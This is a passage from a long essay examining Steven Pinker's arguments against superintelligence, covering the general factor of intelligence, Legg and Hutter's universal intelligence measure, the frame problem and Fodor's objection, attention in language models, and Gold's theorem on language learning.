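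Aaronson pointed out that these examples differ. We could recognise a perpetual motion machine if we saw one, although it is presumably physically impossible, whereas the description of a square circle makes no sense. If Pinker agrees that we could recognise a superintelligence, he needs some reason to think that one is physically impossible, and Aaronson sees none. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited energy supply all constrained the size of the human brain, which did not evolve to do algebraic number theory. It would be surprising if such a brain came close to the greatest intelligence that is physically possible.

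Pinker clarified that by "incoherent" he meant that superintelligence corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world and is a projection of our imagination. Aaronson answered with the example of the digital computer. A sceptic in the nineteenth century could have asked why anybody would expect one device to play music, store books, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations. The list looks as arbitrary as Superman's powers, but all these jobs turned out to involve storing and transforming symbols, and one kind of machine does them all. People have to investigate the items on a list to find out whether they share a mechanism, and neither example can settle that question for intelligence.

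Pinker also has an economic argument. He asks why anyone would want to copy human intelligence in a machine, any more than a mechanical engineer would want to copy the fragile human body. The best automatic driver, in his view, does not also need to be a good babysitter. He compares the idea to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners predicted in the 1960s, which are physically possible but would be very hard to build and of doubtful benefit. The argument is sound if a general machine costs much more than a collection of special ones. But general-purpose computers turned out to be cheaper than collections of special devices, which is why people carry one telephone instead of a separate calculator, camera and music player.

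Aaronson's last question to Pinker was about the word "tool". He wrote that we can think of aeroplanes and smartphones as mere tools because there are still so many things we do that they can't. He asked whether Pinker would still say "just a tool" of a device that did everything important better than us, or whether he was predicting that none would appear for thousands of years. Pinker replied by discussing difficulty and cost. He warned against predicting what technology will never do, and equally against predicting what it will do from imagination alone.

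### The general factor in test scores

According to Aaronson's summary of her post, the blogger Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker himself defends the validity of *g*, the general factor of human intelligence. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed *g* in 1904, after finding that children who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. It accounts for much of the variation in people's scores on nearly every intelligence test, and it correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. Constantin asked whether it was so unreasonable to think that *g* would still make sense some way above the highest human score.

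To see what kind of thing *g* is, it helps to work through a small example. Statisticians often look for the *first principal component* of a table of scores. This is the single number per person (or per system) from which one can reconstruct all the scores with the least error. Here are some invented scores for four AI systems on three tests:

| System | Translation | Arithmetic | Programming | Average |
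|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 35 | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| C | 55 | 50 | 75 | 60 |
| D | 85 | 90 | 65 | 80 |

The average on each test is 50. If we guess 50 for all twelve scores, the squared errors add up to 7,400. If we instead guess each system's own average for all three of its scores, they add up to only 1,400. The first principal component is usually a weighted sum, in which some tests count for more than others, but in this table it is equivalent to the average in the last column. It therefore accounts for 6,000 of the 7,400, or 81 per cent of the variation.

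That is a large share, but the remaining 19 per cent can change how two systems compare on a particular test. System D is well ahead of system C overall but worse at programming. The component accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in translation but 69 per cent in programming.

In his answer to Constantin, Pinker still supported *g*, but said that it measures differences among people, who occupy a narrow range, and has little to do with how thinking works. He compared it to the global rating a consumer magazine can give each car, because cars with powerful engines tend to have good suspension and sound systems too. Similarly, good swimmers in the pentathlon may also tend to be good at fencing and shooting. Neither correlation explains how engines or bodies work, and imagining a "supervehicle" with an extremely high rating does not help anyone build one.

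Pinker added that one can always extract a first component from correlated scores. This is true, but the component's size depends on how strongly the scores are correlated. In a large table of scores from three unrelated and equally variable tests, it would account for only about a third of the variation.

He also observed that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ, we have had it since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, and old-fashioned AI programs could beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary questions, analogies and shape puzzles. None of this helped anyone build a self-driving car or cure cancer. I think this is the best part of his answer, because it shows that a test can indicate general ability in people but not in machines. People who remember long strings of digits tend to be good at other things too, whereas a program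 written to store digits is good only at that. So finding a general factor in one population doesn't show that another has one, and the only way to find out whether language models have one is to test them.

Even among people, a general factor need not reflect a single underlying quantity. The newsletter Notes from the Circus cites a model that Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, in which separate mental abilities help one another develop. A child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary may help her reason. Her scores on different tests will then rise together even though no single quantity causes them to. This account fits the correlations as well as the idea of a single quantity does.

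The newsletter also uses the psychologist Joel Michell's 1997 argument that something is a quantity only if its amounts add up, as lengths do. An IQ score shows where a person stands in a group. The scale has no zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. The Mohs scale of hardness similarly ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

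This is a good reason to distrust smooth charts of "intelligence" on which equal distances are supposed to mean equal amounts. But Pinker's argument needs more than that, because a ranking can be real without being a quantity. For example, diamond scratches corundum whether or not anyone has measured how much harder it is.

### A formula for general intelligence

In his first essay Pinker wrote that no logician had ever outlined what general intelligence would consist of. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had tried to do this in 2007, and Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, the AI company. Their measure, *universal intelligence*, is the reward that an agent can expect across every environment a computer could generate, with simple environments counting for more:

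Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32.

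Legg and Hutter start from much the same idea as Pinker, since reward plays the part of a goal. Pinker concludes from the variety of goals and environments that there are many intelligences, whereas Legg and Hutter take a weighted sum of an agent's performance across environments. Their measure does not require omniscience, because even the highest-scoring agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to learn from what happens. But AIXI is an ideal that no real computer could run, and nobody can compute the measure exactly either.

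The choice of weights is a more serious problem. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *reference machine* that runs it, and there is no principled way to choose one. Suppose there are only two environments, with program lengths of 3 and 5 bits. One agent scores 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, and another agent scores 0.5 and 1. The first agent has the higher weighted total, 0.116 to 0.094. On another reference machine the two lengths might be swapped, and then the second agent has the higher total, 0.141 to 0.041.

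Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that with an unfavourable reference machine, AIXI scores close to the minimum, while an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. They called universal intelligence "entirely subjective". Notes from the Circus concludes that if even the formal theory gives no scale independent of the measurer's choices, a line through test scores shouldn't be called "intelligence".

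So Pinker was wrong that nobody had tried, but the outcome partly supports him. Which of two agents is more intelligent can depend on which environments one cares about, as he says in step 2. The weights make no difference, though, when one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because that agent gets the higher score on every reference machine. Pinker complained that definitions of general intelligence such as "smarter than humans in every way" are circular, because they leave "smarter" undefined. Comparing performance on tasks avoids the circle. A machine that does every task at least as well as the best person is better than people, and this comparison doesn't require a scale of intelligence, a general factor or agreement about which tasks matter most.

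### Super-sized machines

Garfinkel and colleagues made the same point in a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*. They pretended to prove that machines can never be larger than people, arguing that "size" is not one thing because some people are tall and thin and others are short and fat. Alexander retells the joke in his own open letter to Pinker and adds the examples of a snake, which may be many feet long but only a few inches high, and a bubble, which can have a large surface but contain hardly any matter. Size does vary in these ways, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person without qualification.

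Alexander thinks all words are vague in borderline cases and useful in extreme ones. The ship is an extreme case because it is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any person, so it doesn't matter which of these we mean by "bigger". Similarly, the fact that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't by itself show that machines can't exceed us. But shipbuilders know how to increase length, width and height together. To apply the joke to future machines, we would also need to know that the abilities of AI systems grow together, or at least that all of them keep growing.

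Alexander thinks they do. He says his argument requires only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point this will take machines past people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he knows of no good reason to expect that to happen just below the human level. He answers the objection that AI is "spiky", far better than people at some things and worse at others, by saying that a system that keeps improving should eventually overtake people even at the things it is relatively bad at.

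Alexander quotes Pinker as claiming, in the letter of September 2026, that believers in superintelligence extrapolate a quantity from animals to dull humans to smart humans to AI, and end with "perfect omniscience". Alexander doesn't mention omniscience in his argument, so on that point they aren't addressing each other's claims. They do disagree about whether extrapolating makes sense, and there is some evidence on that question.

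### One factor among language models

Alexander first points to animals, saying that psychologists have found something like *g* in rats, that Reader, Hager and Laland found it in primates, and that MacLean and colleagues extended similar work to birds. He suggests that the factor may depend on little more than the number of neurons. If so, this answers part of Pinker's complaint that *g* describes only a narrow range of humans, though animals, like people, are products of natural selection.

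For machines, Alexander cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who compared many language models' scores on tests of grammar, trivia, programming and other things. He reports that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance, close to the share in the invented table above. He says this is true of "any benchmark", but such a figure normally describes all the tests together, and the share for a particular test may be much lower, as it was for programming in the example.

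He also points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into one number, somewhat like an IQ. Michell's warning applies here too. Equal steps on the index need not be equal amounts of intelligence, and a method designed to give each model one number will do so even if the model's abilities vary widely. Alexander's better evidence is that the index closely matches people's impressions of which models are more capable.

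There are two reasons not to make too much of the 80 per cent. First, comparing small, old language models with large, new ones may produce a big general factor because the systems differ so widely. Height, length and weight likewise rise together almost perfectly across mice, people and elephants, but much more loosely among adult humans. Second, tests of grammar or trivia, and any factor extracted from them, do not measure whether a system can look after a baby or empty a dishwasher, to take two of Pinker's examples.

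We can also use the factor to predict that a model which is good at translation is probably good at programming, but not to explain what the model does in either task. The same pattern could arise because one general procedure inside the network handles many tasks, because bigger networks have room for more separate procedures, or because companies with more money improve everything at once. The test scores therefore don't refute Pinker's horsepower point.

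But the comparison with cars fails in one respect. A stronger engine doesn't improve a car's sound system, but Alexander says that a language model's skills, such as translating, writing sonnets and forecasting political events, get better together, often without anyone having trained the additional skills. He thinks the common cause is the number of weights and the amount of training data, much as the number of neurons might be in animals (he calls this part of his view speculative). If that is right, engineers can raise the general factor by adding weights and training data, and expect many abilities to improve without knowing how any of them works, just as people bred faster horses long before they understood muscles.

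Without a known mechanism, though, nobody can say how far the lever will raise abilities or which ones it will leave behind. A single factor can account for 80 per cent of past variation even if some important skill hardly improves. In the invented table, the average rises by 20 points from system C to system D, while programming falls by 10. Alexander's answer to spikiness assumes that every ability keeps rising until it passes the human level, but a rising average doesn't guarantee this. Physical skills, or skills that need years of feedback from the world, might lag for a long time.

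### Which version of the claim survives

None of these replies refutes Pinker's claim that there will be no omniscient solver. Any machine will have to learn about the world by observation and experiment, and some experiments will be slow. Aaronson's and Alexander's arguments are both compatible with this. The claim counts against stories in which a machine learns how to do everything just by thinking in a sealed room, but it doesn't show how a machine would compare with people, who face the same limits.

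Pinker's argument does not rule out a machine that is better than people at everything. To do that, it would have to show that some human task is out of reach for any machine that can do the others, and none of its six steps identifies such a task. His doubts here are practical ones. People do a great many tasks, each may be harder to automate than it looks, and perhaps nobody will want to pay for a machine that does them all. These are sensible cautions about how long such a machine might take to build. They give the engineering claim some support, but only as a forecast, and that forecast does not follow from a definition of intelligence.

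Flexibility requires much less than omniscience or superiority at everything. A person who moves to a new country, takes an unfamiliar job and learns to cook with strange ingredients is flexible, even if she is mediocre at all of it. According to Pinker, she does this with a mind made of many specialised mechanisms. If he is right, being made of many mechanisms doesn't prevent an artificial mind from being flexible either, and the difficulty is getting the mechanisms to work together on something new.

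## How a mind made of specialised parts could be flexible

In *The Language Instinct* (1994), long before his exchange with Aaronson, Pinker wrote about how hard it would be to give a machine ordinary human flexibility. He said the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". By easy problems he meant things any four-year-old can do, such as recognising a face, picking up a pencil, crossing a room or answering a question. He expected machines to threaten the jobs of stock analysts and petrochemical engineers, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades.

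Pinker's *How the Mind Works* (1997) opens by asking why there are so many robots in fiction and none in real life. He thought a robot that could put away the dishes or run simple errands would not arrive in the twentieth century, and probably not in the twenty-first. It would need good eyes and hands, and also common sense, much of which consists of facts too obvious to mention, such as that when Edna goes to church, her head goes with her. People know an enormous number of these facts, and a robot would have to store them and find the right ones in time.

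### A robot, a battery and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), illustrates the difficulty with a story that Pinker retells in his book. A robot called R1 has to rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb will soon go off. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory, but its program does not infer that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

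The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which works out the side effects of an action before it acts. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while it is still proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The designers then give a third robot, R2D1, a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant. R2D1 sits outside the room, ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications one by one, until the bomb goes off.

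The labels don't save time because R2D1 has to derive each implication before labelling it. A thousand stored facts make 499,500 pairs, and something might follow from any of them. People somehow notice the bomb without considering the walls.

Dennett gives the example of making himself a turkey sandwich at midnight. He doesn't consider whether opening the fridge will blow up the kitchen. But he would act differently if someone told him that the turkey was poisoned or the plate was dirty, so his behaviour is sensitive to a huge range of facts that he never consciously checks.

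When John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term "frame problem" in 1969, they meant something narrower. They wanted to describe actions in formal logic, where a program can conclude only what follows from the statements it is given. From the statement that painting a chair changes its colour, it cannot conclude that the chair keeps its shape or that the neighbour's cat stays asleep. Someone has to add those statements. With 100 kinds of action and 100 properties, a program could need nearly 10,000 statements about what does not change.

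A general rule that things stay the same unless an action changes them would avoid this, but it has an open-ended list of exceptions. Moving an object normally doesn't change its colour, but it does if you move the object into a pot of paint, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. In classical logic, new information never cancels an old conclusion, so researchers developed *non-monotonic* logics in which it can. Shanahan and Baars (2005) write in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* that these logics and better ways of representing actions more or less solved the narrow problem in the 1990s. That left the broader problem of finding what is relevant without checking everything, which Jerry Fodor used against Pinker.

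### Fodor's objection

Fodor (1935–2017) was a philosopher who did as much as anyone to develop the computational theory of mind. His book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) was an influential defence of the idea that the mind has specialised parts. A *module* in his strict sense is *encapsulated*, meaning it cannot use information from elsewhere in the mind even when that information would help. For example, a visual illusion persists after you learn that it is one, which suggests that parts of the visual system have no access to your beliefs. An encapsulated module can be fast because it has little information to search. Fodor thought that vision and sentence parsing worked like this but reasoning did not.

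Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), a reply to *How the Mind Works*, concentrates on *abduction*, or inference to the best explanation. Almost anything a person believes might affect which explanation is best. Pinker's example is the definition of art, which may depend on whether all cultures have art. That may depend on how old art is, which depends on radiocarbon dating of cave paintings. A discovery about radioactive decay could therefore affect how art should be defined. A module without access to beliefs about physics would miss the connection, while one with access to every belief would seem to be in R2D1's position.

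Fodor concedes that many sealed modules could in principle divide the work, but he says something would still have to send each situation to the right module. Before a module for detecting cheats can start work, for example, the mind has to recognise that it is dealing with a social exchange. Fodor thinks this recognition already requires abduction.

Fodor also argues that classical computation cannot do abduction at all. A classical computer responds to the form of a symbol, which is the same wherever the symbol occurs. But the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago and not a plan to drive there. He concludes that the form of a thought cannot determine how much it complicates a plan, because that depends on the plan.

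Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, call this argument self-defeating. Fodor defines the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines how much it complicates any given theory. He then assumes, though his definition doesn't require it, that if this property is the same everywhere, the belief must add the same amount of complexity to every theory. A jigsaw piece keeps its shape when you move it to another puzzle, but it may fit in one and not the other. Similarly, a program can compare the unchanging symbol for "no wind" with the symbols in two plans and get different results. That answers the claim that computation cannot detect such effects, but it doesn't explain how a system selects which beliefs to compare. Ludwig and Schneider treat this separately, as the problem of relevance.

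### Pinker's reply

Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), argues that Fodor expects too much of ordinary reasoning. Many of Fodor's examples come from the history of science, such as the discovery that metals need not be solid. Thousands of scientists made such discoveries over centuries, using instruments and criticising one another's work, and historians tend to leave out the false starts. Someone thinking alone for a few seconds does much worse. Fodor had asked how anyone could decide whether to invest in potato futures when so many beliefs are relevant. Pinker answers that people listen to a brother-in-law or a confident stranger on the telephone, and often lose their money. If human reasoning relies on such rules of thumb (heuristics), a machine does not need perfect abduction to match it.

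Pinker also describes *constraint satisfaction networks*, which can take many beliefs into account at once. Each unit in the network stands for a possible belief and has a number for how confident the system is in it. Links between units make compatible beliefs strengthen each other and incompatible ones weaken each other. All the numbers change together until they stabilise.

His example is the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways. Some units represent one corner as nearer, and others represent the opposite corner as nearer. The links between units push the network towards a single consistent cube, although no unit processes the whole drawing. Similarly, thinking about liquid mercury might activate a person's knowledge that water is liquid only at certain temperatures. The person may then infer that whether a metal is liquid also depends on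 its temperature.

Pinker's specialised parts also interact rather than working as sealed modules. He prefers to compare them to organs, which constantly affect one another, rather than to a Swiss army knife, which John Collins, in a review of Fodor's book, calls the governing metaphor of evolutionary psychology. Pinker suggests about two dozen emotions and reasoning faculties. Each reasoning faculty has basic assumptions that guide its search, so people don't waste time on irrelevant information. They predict how a rock will fall from its size and shape, and what a person will do from what she wants. Simple cues can also help to send information to the right faculty. In 1944, for example, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people automatically see certain moving shapes as agents trying to help or hurt one another.

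Fodor replied in the same issue of *Mind & Language*. He had already questioned the appeal to heuristics in his book, arguing that choosing the right one may itself require abduction. For example, whether to take Jones's advice about potatoes depends on what you believe about Jones, which may depend on many other things.

Pinker's answer that people often choose badly is true but incomplete because, as Shanahan and Baars point out, it doesn't explain how people ever find relevant information. The investor who trusts the wrong brother-in-law has still thought of a possible source of advice rather than something irrelevant, such as the colour of the wallpaper. Constraint networks are a better reply, but the example of a cube drawing involves only a handful of possible beliefs, so it doesn't show that the method would work for everything a person knows. Pinker allows that all such models may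 fail in the long run, and claims only that Fodor has not found a reason why they must.

### What the dispute implies for machines

If Fodor is right, a flexible machine needs an idea that nobody had in 2000. He thought abduction was unlikely to be explained by "any kind of theory we have heard of so far", and he advised his colleagues to wait until someone had a good idea. Borrowing Chomsky's distinction between problems and mysteries, he called the question of what model of the mind to try next a mystery. This is a strong version of the engineering claim, but it does not support the in-principle claim, because the human brain is a physical mechanism that does find relevant information.

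In Pinker's view, no single missing ingredient would make a machine flexible, so building a flexible machine is a huge engineering job. Someone would have to give it a working knowledge of objects, living things, tools and other minds, and then connect these parts. That is why he could be so pessimistic about household robots while seeing no barrier between minds and machines.

The two views also suggest different patterns of progress. If one discovery is missing, machines might make little progress towards flexibility for decades and then improve quickly. If Pinker is right, abilities would probably arrive more gradually, because each would need its own work, unless engineers find a method that produces many of them together.

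### A shared workspace

Shanahan and Baars doubt that Fodor has identified a computational obstacle. Fodor says that the whole set of a person's beliefs is far too large to search, but size alone need not be a problem. A program that stores a billion items in a sorted tree needs only about 30 comparisons to find one, because each comparison rules out about half of those that remain. R1 could have avoided disaster just by looking up everything in its memory about the wagon.

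Keyword searches help less when nothing obvious connects two facts, as with radiocarbon dating and the definition of art. Shanahan and Baars therefore also use *global workspace theory*, which Baars developed as a theory of consciousness, to explain how a brain could bring distant information together. In this theory, many specialised processes run at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the other processes, which respond to it and compete again.

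Suppose someone looks at an inkblot that resembles an elephant. On Fodor's picture, it seems a central process would have to check whether the blot resembles a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In a workspace, a process that responds to elephant shapes is always running and produces a strong signal when the blot appears, so nothing has to check and reject the other possibilities one at a time. In Dennett's story, a process for detecting danger could respond as soon as the plan to move the wagon entered the workspace.

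This would explain how specialised parts could produce flexible thought, because any part can contribute to any problem without a dispatcher deciding in advance which one to consult. Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, also tries to build flexible thought from modules, and he proposes that language combines their outputs. If he is right, Pinker's specialised mind would depend on language for its flexibility, as Chomsky believes human thought does.

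There is some evidence that the brain broadcasts information in this way. In a 2001 brain-imaging study by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, words activated only the visual areas for words when people did not consciously see them, but much more of the brain when they did. This supports the broadcasting part of the theory but doesn't explain how the most useful information wins the competition.

Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could give its own relevance a number, and the highest number would win. Much of the frame problem then becomes how to calculate those numbers. Computer models of analogy offer an approach. One model, MAC/FAC, uses a quick, rough filter to find possible matches in memory and then compares those matches carefully. Another, ARCS, can in the worst case take time proportional to the square of the number of stored candidates, so ten times as many memories could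 take a hundred times as long. Shanahan and Baars admit that ARCS gives them only modest support, because a very large memory is what makes the frame problem difficult.

### Attention in language models

Modern language models select information through a mechanism called *attention*. For each piece of text, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It multiplies the piece's query, number by number, with its own key and with the key of every earlier piece, and adds up the products for each key to get a score for how well the two match. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and combines the values in those proportions. Scores of 4, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of about 94 per cent, 5 per cent and just under 2 per cent. The network repeats this in many layers, using its trained weights to calculate the queries, keys and values.

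Suppose the text says that a battery and a bomb are both on a wagon, and that a robot pulls the wagon out of the room. When the model predicts what happens next, attention can weight the mention of the bomb heavily, without the model first deriving a list of implications about the walls and wheels. This is quite close to what Pinker wanted from constraint networks, in which one idea can activate a related one in a single step.

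Attention also gives a practical answer to Fodor's example about the wind. The word "wind" enters the network with the same code in every text. As the word passes through the layers, attention mixes in information from the surrounding words, so its later representation can differ between a plan to sail and a plan to drive. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a separate question in 1988 about whether neural networks can properly handle the structure of thoughts.

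Attention still checks everything within the text. In its standard form, the network compares each piece with itself and every earlier piece, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 pieces and about 50 million for one of 10,000. This is practical because each comparison is simple and computers can do many at once. R2D1, by contrast, examined its implications one after another, a design that Shanahan and Baars call absurd.

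Most of what a language model has learned is in its weights, not in the text it is reading. The model uses these weights directly to calculate each next word, so relevant knowledge can affect the result without a program first searching a list of separate beliefs. But R2D1's difficulty can return when a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Each step takes a limited amount of computation, but something still has to determine how many steps are enough.

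Whether attention solves the frame problem depends on what counts as a solution. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" respond to what is relevant in a particular context. If a network does this but nobody understands why its scores are right, much of Wheeler's problem remains unsolved. An engineer who only wants a machine that finds relevant information may be satisfied. So attention can count against Fodor's pessimism about building flexible machines even if it does not provide the theory of the mind he wanted.

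A sceptic could object that training text shows which facts usually matter together, so a model may do well only on familiar combinations. Pinker thinks people also rely on rules of thumb that worked in the past, so the question is how far a system can go beyond its experience. The best test would use problems that are not usually linked to the facts needed to solve them. It should compare the model with one person working alone, because the connections that most impressed Fodor took whole communities of scientists to find.

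## Mathematical results on what a learner can and cannot learn

Since the 1960s, researchers have proved theorems about how far a learner can generalize beyond the examples it has seen. Linguists and psychologists have used these theorems to argue that children need inborn constraints. More recently, a group of cognitive scientists has claimed to prove that no feasible amount of training will produce a human-like machine.

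### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learning a language purely from examples of its sentences. For his purposes a language is just a set of strings. Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the other definitions, which amount to this:

- A *text* for a language is an endless sequence of its sentences, in any order and with any repetitions, that includes every sentence at least once. Nobody ever tells the learner that a string is not in the language.
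- A *learner* is any rule that takes the sentences so far and returns a guess about which language they come from.
- A learner *identifies* a language *in the limit* if, on every text for that language, there comes a point after which its guess is always right. The learner need not know when it has reached that point.
- A learner identifies a class of languages if it identifies every language in the class.

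Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

To see why, take languages whose only letter is *a*. Let L₁ be {a}, L₂ be {a, aa}, L₃ be {a, aa, aaa} and so on, and let L∞ contain every string of *a*'s. Suppose some learner could identify all of them. We can then fool it as follows:

1. Give the learner "a" over and over. If we did this forever it would be a text for L₁, so at some point the learner must guess L₁.
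2. As soon as it does, switch to "aa". If we repeated "aa" forever, the whole sequence would be a text for L₂, because it already contains "a". So at some point the learner must guess L₂.
3. Then switch to "aaa" until the learner guesses L₃, and carry on in the same way.

The resulting sequence includes every string of *a*'s, so it is a text for L∞. But the learner keeps moving from L₁ to L₂ to L₃ and so on, and never settles on L∞, so it does not identify L∞ after all. The same argument works with any other infinite language, because we can introduce its sentences one at a time.

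The difficulty is that positive examples never correct a guess that is too large. A cautious learner, which always guesses the smallest language containing what it has heard, identifies every finite language but never L∞. A bold learner that guesses L∞ is right if the language is L∞, but if the language is L₃, nothing it hears will contradict that guess. Correction would solve the problem, because the learner could guess L∞ until told that, say, "aaaa" is wrong, and then become cautious.

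Gold's result covers the kinds of grammar that linguists and computer scientists use. For example, *context-free grammars* have rules like those that produce "John thinks that Mary slept". They can generate any finite language by listing its sentences, and they can generate many infinite languages. So no learner can identify all the context-free languages from positive examples.

### From the theorem to inborn constraints

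In 1979 Pinker surveyed formal models of language learning and argued that they bear strongly on whether language has an innate basis. People have used Gold's theorem to argue that it does, roughly as follows. If a child could guess any language, her possible guesses would include a class like Gold's, and positive examples would not reliably lead her to the right one. Children do learn their languages, and many psychologists think they get little usable correction from adults, so something must restrict their guesses. Since this restriction has to work early and looks too complicated to learn, it is probably inborn.

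Restricting the grammars a learner has to consider can help. In the 1980s, Chomsky suggested that universal grammar leaves only a limited number of choices open, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects. Thirty yes-or-no choices would allow about a billion grammars, and every finite class of languages is identifiable. The learner only has to guess a language that fits the examples and contains no smaller language that also fits.

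But Johnson thinks the argument from Gold's theorem fails because it uses "learnable" in two senses. Gold's learner must find exactly the right language from every possible text, including texts designed to mislead it, but it has unlimited time. A child has only a few years, but she has to succeed only in normal surroundings and can end up with a language slightly different from her parents'. Neither kind of success implies the other. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator could compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no trouble for people who use calculators.

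Gold's setting is very different from the one in which children learn language. In the proof above, someone watches the learner's guesses and withholds "aa" until the learner has settled on L₁, which parents don't do. Johnson lists a 1989 work by Pinker among those whose conclusions about children's need for correction go further than the theorem supports.

Even if children's guesses need a restriction, the theorem doesn't show that the restriction is specific to language. Gold's strings could equally be melodies or sequences of moves in a game. A general limit on memory might keep a child from considering most possible languages, and it would restrict what she could learn about music and games too. The theorem also doesn't show that the restriction is innate, since innateness isn't part of the mathematics.

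Critics of the argument have also misread the theorem. Some dismissed it because real children have biases and limited memories, but Johnson points out that the theorem covers every learner, including learners like these. A bias affects which languages a learner can identify, but no bias enables it to identify them all. Others thought Gold had shown that complicated grammars are unlearnable. However, a class containing a single language is learnable no matter how complicated the language is, because a learner can guess that language every time.

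In 1986 Chomsky warned that work related to this mathematics dealt with sets of sentences rather than what a speaker knows, and that it ignored how sentences are built up from phrases. Johnson replies that the learner's guess can stand for a state of mind, and that including structure only makes the task harder. The learner would then have to find the right structure for each sentence as well as the right set of sentences, which is impossible if it cannot find the set.

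### Learners that use probability

Gold's result changes if the sentences arrive at random. Suppose that speakers of L∞ say "a" half the time, "aa" a quarter of the time, "aaa" an eighth of the time, and so on. If a learner hears 100 sentences and none is longer than "aaa", the language could still be L∞, but the chance of such a sample would be (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 600,000. L₃ is a much better guess. The learner can therefore use the absence of longer sentences as evidence against L∞, much as it would use a correction. It cannot do this in Gold's setting, where an adversary can hold back "aaaa" for as long as it likes.

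James Horning used this idea in his 1969 doctoral thesis to study context-free grammars whose rules have probabilities. His learner balances how simple a grammar is against how well it predicts the sample. Under certain conditions, it settles on a correct grammar with probability 1. But it compares grammars one after another, which would be far too slow for a language like English.

Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi proved a more general result in 2007. They assumed only that some computable process produces the text, and considered a learner that takes into account every program that could produce it, giving shorter programs more weight, as Legg and Hutter did with environments. If the text consists of 0s and 1s, the expected squared errors in the learner's predictions add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the process. If that program is a million bits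 long, the total is at most about 350,000 however long the text goes on, so the average error shrinks towards zero. Nothing in this learner is specific to language. It is an ideal, because no real computer could consider every program.

In 2022 Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi described a learner that runs on a computer. It searches for short programs that would produce the strings it has seen, building them from simple operations such as joining two lists or taking the first item of a list. They tested it on 74 artificial languages, and it found the right program for almost all of them from small numbers of positive examples. In one of these languages, every string is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, as in "aaabbb", and another adds the same number of *c*'s. A grammar that specifies only which letters may follow each letter cannot describe either pattern.

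This is good evidence that a learner can find such patterns without starting from a narrow list of possible grammars. It is weaker evidence about English, which is far more complicated than any of the 74 languages. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), an essay on language models and the debate about innateness, adds that formal rules generated the strings, so the data may already have had a language-like structure. The programs could also call themselves, a form of the recursion that Chomsky, Hauser and Fitch had singled out. A defender of Chomsky could therefore say that Yang and Piantadosi had built in the important part, though recursion is useful for many things besides language.

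### Producing a language without identifying it

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) changes Gold's problem to reflect that speakers have to produce sentences of their language but don't have to pick the language out of a list. The learner still sees positive examples from an unknown language on a known, possibly infinite list, but it has to output a new string each time instead of guessing the language. It succeeds if, after some point, all its outputs belong to the language. Every language on the list must be infinite, because the learner could run out of new strings in a finite one. This excludes L₁, L₂ and L₃.

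Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list, although identification is still impossible for many of them. In one of their examples, each set contains evenly spaced whole numbers that either go up forever from a starting number or go on forever in both directions. Whenever the learner settles on a starting number, an adversary can show it a lower one, so it may never find out whether there is a starting number. But once it has seen 5 and 8, it can safely output 11, 14, 17 and so on, because every such set that contains 5 and 8 also contains those numbers.

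Most lists are less convenient, and for them the algorithm works like this:

1. Cross out every language that the examples have ruled out.
2. Call a remaining language *critical* if it lies wholly inside every remaining language that comes before it on the list.
3. At each step, look one place further down the list, and output a new string from the last critical language found so far.

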